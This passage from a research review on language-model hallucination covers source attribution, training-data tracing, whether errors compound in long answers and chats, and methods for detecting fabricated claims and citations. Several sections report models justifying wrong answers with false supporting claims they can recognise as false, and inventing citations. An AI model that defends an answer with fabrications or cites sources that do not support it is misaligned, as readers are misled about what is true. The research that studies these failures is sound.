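*Grounded Inference* (O'Neill, 2026) makes a better case by comparing models with ordinary software. In an ordinary program, a variable set to 5 keeps that value until an instruction changes it, and a program that can't find the variable reports an error. If someone writes "x = 5" in a long chat, the model may ignore that text and use another plausible value without warning. O'Neill recommends keeping such values in a database and having ordinary code check the model's output. This is sensible, but the paper offers no experiment to show how often the problem occurs. The argument also concerns a model that uses its context unreliably, which is different from losing information between calls.

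*Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (Haque, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference. The researchers asked 11 open models to copy lists of long decimal numbers into a program. With 100 numbers, about 41% of the attempts were perfect. With 300 or 500, none of the 4,400 attempts was. Haque and colleagues explain that a model has no counter for its place in the list and must work out its place again from the context at every token. However, the best attempts at 500 numbers included only about 270, so the software may have cut the output short, and the researchers didn't have the output lengths to rule this out. They supplied the whole list in the same call, so a loss of information between calls can't explain the errors.

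Hallucinations also occur in the first call of a chat, when there is no earlier call, so statelessness can't be their general cause. DeepSeek-V3 gave its wrong birthdays in response to a single question, and an equally stateless call can return the right date for Einstein. The database with a calculator that Kalai and colleagues describe would never hallucinate, even if it ran without memory of earlier calls. Statelessness does explain why an error can come back in a new chat after the user has corrected it, and why a chatbot can contradict a choice it made in discarded reasoning.

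Within a call, software caches numbers derived from the hidden states of earlier tokens and reuses them for later ones, so the model doesn't start from nothing at each token. These numbers can carry information that the visible text doesn't state, such as how likely a date was before the model wrote it.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Claude models use such information. In one example, Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into an answer by Claude Opus 4.1, and in the next turn Claude disowned the word as an accident. When Lindsey repeated the test but added a pattern representing "bread" to the hidden states from before the answer, Claude accepted the word as intentional. Its reply therefore depended on those earlier hidden states as well as on the text. Lindsey stresses that such abilities are highly unreliable.

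This result is compatible with strict statelessness. In normal use, the weights and the text determine the hidden states, so a later call can recompute them from the resent conversation. But the result is evidence against the claim that a model has no way to distinguish its own words from planted ones. Distinguishing checked statements from unchecked ones is a different task, because a date the model generated itself can still be wrong.

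Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2026) take a similar middle position in *Thinking Machines*, a review of mathematical reasoning in language models. They think a model may encode the state of an argument in activations spread across many tokens, without forming a lasting deductive structure. That state may help the model continue a proof, but it isn't a list of verified steps.

### Training a model to name its sources

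Developers can train a model to link facts to their sources. For *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues created 100,000 short documents about invented people and gave each document an identifier. They trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on all the documents, used half of them to teach it to cite identifiers, and tested it on the other half.

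When the identifier appeared only once, at the start or end of a document, the model was poor at citing, probably because it had linked the identifier to the whole document instead of to individual facts. When the identifier followed every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly and named the right document for 47.3% of those correct answers. The repetition also made the training text about 80% longer and the model worse at predicting ordinary text. A single identifier at the end also worked reasonably well if the model learned to recite the rest of the document before citing it.

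Real documents are harder because they state facts in many ways. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 on Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and newly written fictional documents. Adding a title to the end of each passage helped little. Their alternative, active indexing, adds synthetic exercises in which the model answers questions about a named document or names the documents that support a fact. The table shows results for two of the tests.

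| Model | Accuracy score, science questions | Correct citations, science questions | Correct citations, Wikipedia questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, titles added | 65.7% | 2.4% | 24.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, active indexing | 66.6% | 32.6% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1, no such training | 93.0% | 0.0% | 23.0% |

GPT-4.1 could answer most of the science questions but could not name the papers behind the answers. Its score of zero may exaggerate the difference between it and Qwen, because the researchers could limit Qwen's citations to a list of real titles but could not do the same for GPT-4.1. The list kept Qwen from inventing titles, but about two-thirds of its science citations were still wrong after active indexing.

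Another test shows that a model can memorise a source label without being able to use it. After repeated training on the same passages, Qwen could name a document from its full text 74.6% of the time, up from 27.0%. When it had only a question and its own answer, the same training lowered its success rate from 7.8% to 6.0%. With active indexing, the rate on this second task reached 54.2%.

### Tracing answers to training text

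Researchers can also search the training data directly. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of models whose training text is public. The tool searches 3.2 billion documents for the longest word-for-word matches with parts of an answer, selects matches that are long and contain uncommon words, and shows up to ten documents for each. It takes about 4.5 seconds per answer because it uses a sorted index instead of reading through all the text.

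In one example, OLMo generates the statement that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and the user can open a training page with the same words. The tool's developers warn that a match is neither proof that the page caused the answer nor evidence that the answer is true. The page may be wrong, or the model may have learned the fact from pages with different wording.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, looked for the documents that make an answer more likely. Their method compares how training on a document would change the weights with how training on the answer would change them. The influence score is

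$$I(z_m,z_q)=\bar G(z_m)\cdot\bar G(z_q)$$

where $z_m$ is a training document, $z_q$ is the question with its answer, and $\bar G$ is the direction of the change in the weights, after some corrections. A high score means that both would change the weights in a similar direction. To check the results, the researchers trained the model for one more step on a high-scoring document and measured how much the probability of the answer rose.

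In tests on a model with 8 billion parameters, this method was better than keyword search at finding documents that influenced an answer, but keyword search was better at finding documents that stated the fact. Some influential documents contained the fact, while others only reinforced common names or the type of answer a question calls for. An answer may therefore have no single source that the model could cite, even if the model had a perfect record of its training. The documents that influenced an answer and those that stated the fact overlapped more in larger models and after more training.

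In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) still call identifying the most influential training data "a fundamental open problem". Their method adjusts the weights to make a generated text slightly more or less likely, then measures which training samples become easier or harder to predict. *DataDignity* (2026) addresses the narrower problem of finding the document that best supports an answer. Its tests use models trained on an invented encyclopedia, along with decoy documents that cover the same topics but lack the crucial facts. Adding information from the models' activations to text search improved results in most tests. Outsiders can't apply such methods to most leading commercial models because, as Hohensinner and colleagues point out, major developers keep the origins of their training data secret.

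## Whether errors compound as text grows

As a model writes a long answer, its own words make up more and more of the context, and nothing there records which of them anyone has checked. This is the starting point of a common argument that long answers are bound to go wrong:

1. Nothing in the context marks a statement that the model has generated as unverified.
2. The model therefore continues from its earlier statements as if they were true.
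3. An early error therefore makes later errors more likely.
4. Longer pieces of work are therefore less reliable than short ones.

The first premise is mostly right, but a model can itself label a statement as unverified, for example by writing "I have not confirmed this date", and that label stays in the context as the model continues. The hidden states behind the visible text may also carry signs of doubt. The rest of the argument depends on how models use this information and on what "less reliable" means.

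### Accumulation and compounding

Suppose each claim in a text has a 2% chance of being false, whatever happens to the other claims. The chance that a text with *n* claims contains at least one error is

$$1-(1-0.02)^n$$

If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being false, a text with 50 claims has a 64% chance of containing at least one error, and a text with 100 claims has an 87% chance. Length therefore matters to a reader who needs every claim to be right. The errors accumulate without causing one another, and on average 2% of the claims are false at any length, so taking a single date from a long text is as risky as taking it from a short one.

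Errors compound if one error raises the chance of the next. Suppose the error rate is 2% until the first mistake and 10% after it. The chance that a 50-claim text contains an error is 64%, the same as if the rate had stayed at 2%, because the rate changes only after the first error. But the average number of errors rises from 1 to about 2.5, and the fiftieth claim is false 7% of the time. Counting the texts that contain an error therefore can't reveal compounding. Researchers have to compare a model's error rate after a mistake with its error rate after correct text.

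The same arithmetic applies to tasks in which every step has to be right. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, write the chance of completing *t* steps as $p^t$, where *p* is the chance of getting one step right. The number of steps at which the success rate falls to *s* is then

$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets 98% of steps right has an even chance of finishing about 34 steps. At 99% the figure is 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is 693. Sinha and colleagues took their assumptions from a 2023 debate in which the AI researcher Yann LeCun showed a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". But they point out that, by the same formula, a small gain in accuracy per step can make much longer tasks possible.

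The formula assumes that a model never corrects a mistake. Suppose a model keeps a running total, and each step has a 2% chance of making a correct total wrong and a 20% chance of correcting a wrong one. The chance that the total is wrong then levels off at 0.02/(0.02 + 0.20), or about 9%, however long the task lasts. Without correction, it would be 64% after 50 steps and would keep rising towards 100%, so even a fairly poor ability to correct mistakes changes the conclusion.

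### Justifying a wrong answer

Early evidence that errors compound came from models that answered first and explained afterwards. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. One set asked whether a number was prime, another whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and the third whether a series of flights connected two cities.

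When asked whether a number was prime, GPT-4 opened its answer with "yes" or "no" 96% of the time, and ChatGPT did so 98% of the time. Checking whether a number is prime takes several steps of calculation, but a model that opens this way has to answer in a single token. ChatGPT got 40% of the questions right and GPT-4 got 17%. Each wrong answer came with a justification. For example, GPT-4 stated that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685.

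The researchers then opened a new session and asked the same model to check each false claim separately, for example whether 9677 is divisible by 13. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues call these errors snowballed hallucinations, because the model makes them to support an earlier answer even though it can recognise them as false. The percentages may somewhat overstate this ability, because the correct answer was always "no" and a model that tended to answer "no" would also have done well.

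Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question led the models to reason before committing to an answer. Their error rates were then zero on the senator questions, at most 10% on the prime number questions and at most 30% on the flight questions. But a false step in the reasoning could still lead to another. In one answer, ChatGPT listed three flights from a city that had only two, then based its next step on the nonexistent flight. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a snowballed hallucination.

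*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) suggests that a false premise or a repeated wrong answer in the context strengthens the association with the false continuation, just as mentioning *The Lion King* makes "Elton John" more likely. Zhang and colleagues expected training to help, and proposed using examples where a wrong answer is followed by an apology and the right answer. They had seen GPT-4 withdraw an answer this way a few times.

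### Putting errors into a chat history

A model could also do worse late in a conversation because the context has grown long, or because the later questions are harder. Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment that separates these causes from the effect of earlier errors. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. Each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

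All but the two smallest models, which had 4 billion parameters each, were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in the main test, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which they controlled the share of wrong totals. Even when the whole history was correct, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong totals rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

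A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. So the models became worse at the step itself, rather than just carrying a wrong total forward. In the birthday example, a model that has written 3 July might carry the error forward by giving Kalai's star sign as Cancer, which follows from the wrong date. Self-conditioning would be more like the wrong birthday making the model more likely to get an unrelated book title wrong.

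Three larger models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they also got worse as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues think this may be the downside of a useful ability. A model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, so it may also learn to make errors from a history full of wrong totals.

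This experiment is the best evidence that errors can compound, because the researchers varied the errors while keeping the length and task the same. However, the task was arithmetic with all the facts supplied, and most people wouldn't call a wrong sum a hallucination. It is not yet known whether stating one false fact makes a model more likely to state others.

### HalluHard's three-turn conversations

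*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, February 2026) tested this kind of conversation on a larger scale. Its benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, scientific research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. At every turn, the tested model receives the whole conversation so far. Except in programming, it is instructed to cite a source in the text for each factual claim.

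A judge model extracts the claims, searches the web for evidence and reads the sources in full, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't exist as described or doesn't fully support it. Programming answers seldom cite anything, so the judge checks them for invented packages, faulty installation commands and functions that don't exist. One such error makes the whole answer count as a hallucination. To limit costs, the researchers used 100 opening questions in each of the three citation fields and checked up to five claims per answer. They used all 200 programming questions.

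To test the judge, two postgraduates checked more than 120 claims from ten answers about research. The judge agreed with their consensus 97% of the time on whether a reference was correct and 88% of the time on whether it supported the claim. The postgraduates agreed with each other 93.5% of the time on the first question and 92.5% on the second. In law, a reviewer checked 100 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 94% of those about references and 86% of those about support. Many of the disagreements were about strictness, such as whether a loose paraphrase counts as supported. The measured hallucination rates are therefore approximate, and they include true claims that the cited source doesn't contain.

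The table gives the percentage of hallucinated claims, or of faulty answers for programming, averaged over the three turns.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
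| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Without search, the models' average rates ranged from 53.8% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning to 85.1% for the small GPT-5-nano. The rates are high partly because the test requires models to recall exact sources for detailed claims, which is about the hardest task for a model without search. All the models date from 2025, and more capable models did better within each of the main commercial families, so current rates may well be lower.

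Search helped most in research and medicine. In research, it cut the share of claims with a faulty reference from 28% to 6% for GPT-5.2 and from 39% to 7% for Claude. Search made results slightly worse for Claude in programming and GPT-5.2 in law, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

Subtracting these figures from the overall rates gives the share of claims that cited a real source that did not support them. This share fell from about 45% to 23% for Claude, but only from 47% to 46% for GPT-5.2. The likely reason, according to Fan and colleagues, is that GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, which are often available only as PDFs that the models could not open, while Claude relied more on encyclopedic pages.

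### Why the rates changed between turns

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates tended to rise from one turn to the next, which Fan and colleagues attribute to self-conditioning. In the research conversations, between 3.7% and 20.5% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later, depending on the model. Across the seven models they counted, 137 of 1,860 incorrect references reappeared, or about 7%. Models evidently copy some of their own false citations, but most of the errors in later turns were probably new.

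In programming, the rate fell over the three turns. Fan and colleagues attribute this to conversations that begin with a broad request to build something and then narrow to a particular function or bug, which leaves less room for invention. This is plausible, but the same narrowing could also explain why the rate rose in the other fields. For example, a conversation about a legal doctrine may move on to what one court held on one point, which far fewer sources record. Unlike Sinha and colleagues, Fan and colleagues did not replace false claims in the conversation history with true ones, so their study can't separate the effect of earlier errors from that of harder questions.

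Another experiment by Fan and colleagues makes the second explanation more credible. They wrote 350 short questions. Some asked about real but obscure artworks and papers, for example the dimensions of *Surface 6* by Abir Karmakar. Others used the same wording to ask about works that do not exist. The models made up more answers and abstained less often when the work was real but obscure than when it was invented.

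HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* calls this a "dangerous middle zone", where a question seems answerable and the model fills in the most likely details. This fits the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which a partly familiar name could stop the model from refusing to answer. If follow-up questions move a conversation from well-known subjects to obscure details, errors will become more frequent even if earlier errors don't influence later ones.

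### Reasoning and self-correction

Models that reason before they answer seem much less vulnerable to their own earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues repeated the running-total experiment with reasoning turned on in the Qwen3 models, and accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same whatever share of the history was wrong, even when all of it was. Prompting ordinary models to work step by step did not have this effect.

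Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers rather than likely continuations of the text. The software also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model treated each turn more independently. The reasoning the researchers inspected did not refer back to earlier answers. The models therefore seem to have avoided the effect by ignoring the wrong totals rather than noticing and correcting them.

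Explicit checking worked less well. The researchers told models to verify the previous total at every turn and, if necessary, add everything up again. The Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the checks were so long that the models ran out of context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

Reasoning also reduces errors in medicine, though it is less clear that self-correction is responsible. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, tested 11 models on seven tasks. Asking for step-by-step reasoning significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of their comparisons and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 87.6% to more than 97%. They conclude that reasoning lets models verify their work and detect errors. But a model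 may also make fewer errors initially when it works through a problem, as GPT-4 did with the senators. To tell these two explanations apart, researchers would have to count how often a model writes something false and later withdraws it.

On HalluHard, reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's average hallucination rate from 58.8% to 53.8%, but DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one. More reasoning effort did not consistently help either. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46% without reasoning, 29% with low effort, 34% with medium and 26% with high. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every level. More effort also led to longer answers that cited more sources, which gives a model more opportunities to make a mistake.

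### Long tasks

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could look up and add in a single turn while still getting the right total at least 80% of the time. With reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. Without reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 handled no more than six. If errors were independent and GPT-5 never corrected any, its result would imply about one mistake in 9,750 steps. Under the same assumptions, a model with a 2% error rate per step would drop below 80% after 11 steps.

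Agents face harder tasks because they choose their own actions and deal with unexpected results. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They estimate that something like self-conditioning contributed to roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, which tests general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. In one case, a shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results.

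These estimates rest on the researchers' reading of other people's notes. They cover only runs that failed, so they don't measure how often an agent recovers from an early mistake. A difficult task can also cause both the first error and the later ones, without the first causing the rest.

Errors can spread more directly when a system works in several stages. *Structure-Guided Memory Consolidation for Mitigating Compounding Errors in Literature Review Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines systems that search for papers, draw up an outline and then write a review. If the search misses relevant papers, the outline can go off topic, and the text will follow the outline.

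Length itself had less effect. The study measured how fully the cited passages supported the statements in each review. When the target length doubled from about 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, the score of a basic retrieval system fell from 78% to 71%, but it was 80% at 32,000 tokens. None of the other three systems lost much more than one point from the same doubling. The best of them, the researchers' own, checks and stores the results of each stage before starting the next. It scored 98% at both 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. It also searches and revises repeatedly, so storing verified results may account for only part of its lead.

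A given model is usually still more likely to fail at a long task than a short one, because a long task offers more chances to fail. But the length of task that models can handle is not fixed. Sinha and colleagues cite a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the length of software task leading models complete half the time had been doubling about every seven months.

### When forgetting helps

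In several of these experiments, models did better when they could see less of the conversation, which is the opposite of what we would expect if statelessness made errors spread. Within a chat, an error can influence later answers because the software resends it. In the study by Zhang, Press and colleagues, the models could often reject a false claim in a new session that did not contain the answer they had been defending. When Sinha and colleagues let Gemma 3 12B see only the most recent turns of the running-total task, it stayed accurate for longer, and it did better as the visible history got shorter.

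Deleting old text only works if later output doesn't depend on it. The latest running total replaces all the earlier ones, so they can be deleted safely, but a definition on the first page of a contract may determine what a clause on the fiftieth means. A fresh call also loses corrections, such as the user's objection to 3 July, along with the errors. A summary of the old chat could preserve the objection, but it could just as easily state the wrong date as a fact. To delete only the errors, the software would have to distinguish them from the corrections.

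## Why fabricated statements are hard to detect

Anyone reading a chat has to find its errors, as does software meant to delete only those errors. A finished answer usually doesn't include the token probabilities, the pages the software fetched or a record of what anyone checked, so a checker has only the text and perhaps some citations. To get more evidence, the checker has to generate more answers with the same model, use another model, run a search or read the sources.

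### What a reader can tell from the text

For *MonperrusBench* (2026), the software researcher Martin Monperrus asked 29 models for a biography of himself. Several models dated his doctorate to 2007 or 2009 instead of 2008. Others named the wrong university or supervisor, or invented a research group complete with an acronym. Such details suggest knowledge of the subject when a person supplies them, but a model includes them because biographies usually contain them, whether or not it learned the right ones. Monperrus could identify the errors because he knew his own life, but another reader would have no reason to doubt 2007 more than 2008.

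Citations don't help readers tell true answers from false ones, because nearly every answer has them. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), six models instructed to cite their sources gave at least one web address in 85% to 98% of their answers. In the experiment by Abbas and colleagues, answers drawn from model weights had citations about as often as answers drawn from the supplied passages.

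The effort needed to expose a false citation depends on which part is false. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) sorts false references by this effort. A single lookup exposes a conference that doesn't exist or a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) that leads nowhere. If the reference combines real authors with an invented title, the checker has to compare several fields. The hardest cases include titles that differ from a real one by a word or two. Even experts miss such references. GPTZero found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers that passed peer review at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference.

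Errors are even harder to catch when a claim correctly cites a real paper that doesn't support it. HALLMARK leaves out such cases because checking them requires the full text. A reader can confirm that a paper makes a claim by finding the right sentence, but has to read the whole paper to establish that it never does.

### Asking the same question ten times

One way to check a model's answer without a source is to ask the same question several times. If the model has learned the fact, it should give the same answer each time, while guesses should vary. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) measured this variation in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Their software groups answers that mean the same thing and calculates how widely the answers spread across the groups.

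Suppose we ask for someone's birthday ten times. "3 July", "July 3rd" and "the third of July" belong in one group, although a comparison of the words alone would treat them as three answers. To form the groups, a language model judges whether each answer implies the other in the context of the question. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group *c*, the semantic entropy is

$$SE=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$$

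If all ten answers mean 3 July, they form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. If they form five groups of two, each group has a share of 0.2, and the entropy is −5 × 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about 1.61. Ten different dates would give the maximum for ten answers, about 2.30. This simple version works with any chatbot. The main version, which weights the groups by the model's token probabilities, performed about equally well.

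Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true. But the grouping can be wrong. When some answers dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998, the software grouped them separately and reported uncertainty, although all were right.

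To check longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, but it multiplies the number of calls to the model.

The method depends on stateless generation, which makes each new answer independent evidence. If all ten requests were made in one chat, the model might repeat the first date.

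### Errors that repeat

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its semantic entropy is zero, just as it would be if the answer were right. Farquhar and colleagues designed their semantic entropy method to detect arbitrary errors, not errors learned from false training text or caused by faulty reasoning. Farquhar acknowledged in a University of Oxford announcement (2024) that the method won't catch consistent mistakes.

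A language model can give the same wrong answer each time it is asked a question. In an example from *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A et al., 2026), a model was asked three times which sport Masahito Noto plays and answered baseball each time, but Noto is a footballer. The researchers put three sets of factual questions to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When all three answers to a question were wrong, at least two of them matched in 59% to 77% of cases for three of the models, and in 16% to 30% for the fourth, Dream 7B. Many questions that drew a repeated error from one model drew varying errors from another, so whether an error repeats doesn't depend on the question alone.

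*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter definition, counting an error as self-consistent only if 15 further answers all meant the same as the original. It compared detection methods on four models and two sets of questions. The table gives the range of AUROC.

| Method | Errors that varied | Errors that repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
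| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on similar questions | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The first row largely follows from the definition, because the researchers selected the repeated errors for their lack of variation. The other two rows are better evidence that these errors are harder to detect, since neither method measures agreement between answers.

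Repeated errors may also make up a larger share of all errors as models grow. Across models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, varying errors became much rarer with size, while repeated ones stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. Tan and colleagues don't know the cause but suggest it could be common misconceptions in the training data. In the two-answer check by Kalai and colleagues, about a third of the errors made by Gemini 3 Pro, a more recent commercial model, went undetected because both answers matched.

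*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combines semantic entropy with token probabilities, but consistently confident errors remain hard to identify. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) describes two versions of Llama 3 8B that made the same medical error, one of them consistently. A benchmark counts the two errors the same way, but repeated questioning can't expose the consistent one, so detecting it requires evidence from outside the model.

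### Asking a model to check

Asking the same model whether its answer is true takes only one more call, but the check uses the same weights that produced the answer. In the table, this check did worst on the errors the model repeats. A fresh call can still help when the model made a claim only to defend an earlier answer, as in the prime-number experiments by Zhang, Press and colleagues.

A second model has different weights, but that doesn't necessarily make it a better checker. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that the six set-ups with a second model found between 35% and 58% of factual errors, compared with 48% for the alternative review method. On code, only 36% of the second model's objections were correct, compared with 47% for the alternative.

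If both models make the same mistakes, the second check adds less than it seems to. Suppose each accepts a share *a* of false claims and their mistakes have a correlation of *ρ*. The share that both accept is

$$a^2+\rho\,a(1-a)$$

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their mistakes are independent, both will accept 4% of false claims. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.25, both will accept 8%.

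That correlation is realistic. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.25 between the verdicts of 15 open models, and pairs of models wrongly agreed on 13.3% of false claims. Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation but did not eliminate shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more similar among more accurate models and among models from the same developer, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

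Other comparisons found less overlap between models' errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 judge whether work met a list of requirements. On average, their mistakes overlapped by only 16% for research tasks and 21% for coding. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. But their test measured whether Llama would produce the error unprompted, and a model might accept a false claim that it would never have written.

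The context presented with a claim also affects whether a fact-checking model accepts it. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had six models check claims from chatbot answers about rumours on Japanese social media. When the researchers added the original question and the full answer, all four open models became strongly biased towards accepting claims. One of them, LLM-jp-4, labelled 93% of claims as supported, up from 54%, even though it was given the deciding passage and told to judge only the claim. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 changed much less.

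A checker that can look things up catches more errors, but it may also reject more true statements. Kim and colleagues tested this on HALLMARK's references, most of which came from machine-learning conferences.

| Checker | False references caught | Valid references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 21.8% | 4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no lookups | 91.6% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.1, no lookups | 83.7% | 41.1% |
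| GPT-5.1 with up to five database lookups | 96.7% | 47.8% |
| Reference-checking program, then Sonnet 4.6 for doubtful cases | 99.0% | 3.7% |

Sonnet did surprisingly well without lookups, probably because it had learned many of these papers in training. Most models flagged too many papers published after their training data ended, which fits that explanation. With lookups, GPT-5.1 tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned no match, though no database is complete. The result in the last row may be too optimistic because the researchers developed the program alongside the benchmark.

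As with judge models, false alarms matter most when errors are rare. If 20 of 1,000 references are false, Sonnet without lookups would catch about 18 of them and also flag about 158 valid ones. Someone would have to check all 176 flagged references to find the 18 false ones, which is why Kim and colleagues regard the false alarm rate as the main obstacle to using these tools.

### How often people check

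Few people open the sources a chatbot cites. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate how much they trusted each answer. Answers came with no links, one link or five, depending on the group. Some participants got relevant links, while others got links chosen at random from other people's questions.

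Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, although relevant citations raised trust more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants inspected a citation in only 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers that had any. Those who checked more also trusted the answers less, but doubt may have led them to check.

The chatbot wrote each answer first, and the website then searched Google for related pages, so even the relevant links did not show where the answer came from.

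Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, but the students clicked on few references. The highest click rate was about 12%, for ChatGPT. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for some chatbots with poor references. Twelve students can't represent users in general, but data from ordinary browsing also show little checking. Pew Research Center analysed the online activity of 900 US adults in March 2025. According to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*, people clicked on a source in Google's AI summaries only about 1% of the time. Many of them may have wanted a quick answer that wasn't worth checking.

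Researchers often don't check references either. *GhostCite* (2026) reports a survey in which 23 of 30 peer reviewers did not check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected a fake one. Among surveyed authors, 41.5% copied reference records into their papers without checking them.

Checking every claim would take a lot of time and money. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), paid workers needed 129 seconds per text to mark errors, about ten times as long as commercial models. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for three professional judgments. The chatbot answers in their study averaged 11.3 claims, so checking one answer this thoroughly would cost about $85. Semantic entropy is much cheaper, but with Farquhar and colleagues' settings the model must generate ten extra answers per question.

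### What a full log would change

Missing records make checking slower and more expensive, but they explain only part of why errors escape notice. Suppose a company logged everything it could, including the context of every call, every token with its probability, every page the software fetched and every check it ran. The log would show whether the software had retrieved anything before the model wrote a given sentence. In *Mata*, the lawyers could have seen that ChatGPT had opened no court records. Software could automatically flag sentences written without any retrieval, without relying on readers to become suspicious.

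However, without retrieval, the log would have the entry "no source" for true and false statements alike, including Einstein's real birthday and an invented one. The token probabilities would often differ, which is useful evidence, but a repeated error can have high probabilities too. Readers would still have to look up the date to know which one was right.

The experiment by Niwa and colleagues suggests how much a pointer to the right source could help. Each model had to decide whether the evidence supported a claim, refuted it or was insufficient to settle it. The table gives macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms across the three verdicts. A perfect checker would score 1, and random guessing 0.313.

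| Evidence supplied with the claim | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Four open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.549 | 0.600 | 0.444–0.490 |
| Extracts from up to ten pages | 0.700 | 0.705 | 0.458–0.624 |
| Text of the right page | 0.701 | 0.718 | 0.569–0.670 |
| The deciding passage | 0.770 | 0.753 | 0.691–0.752 |

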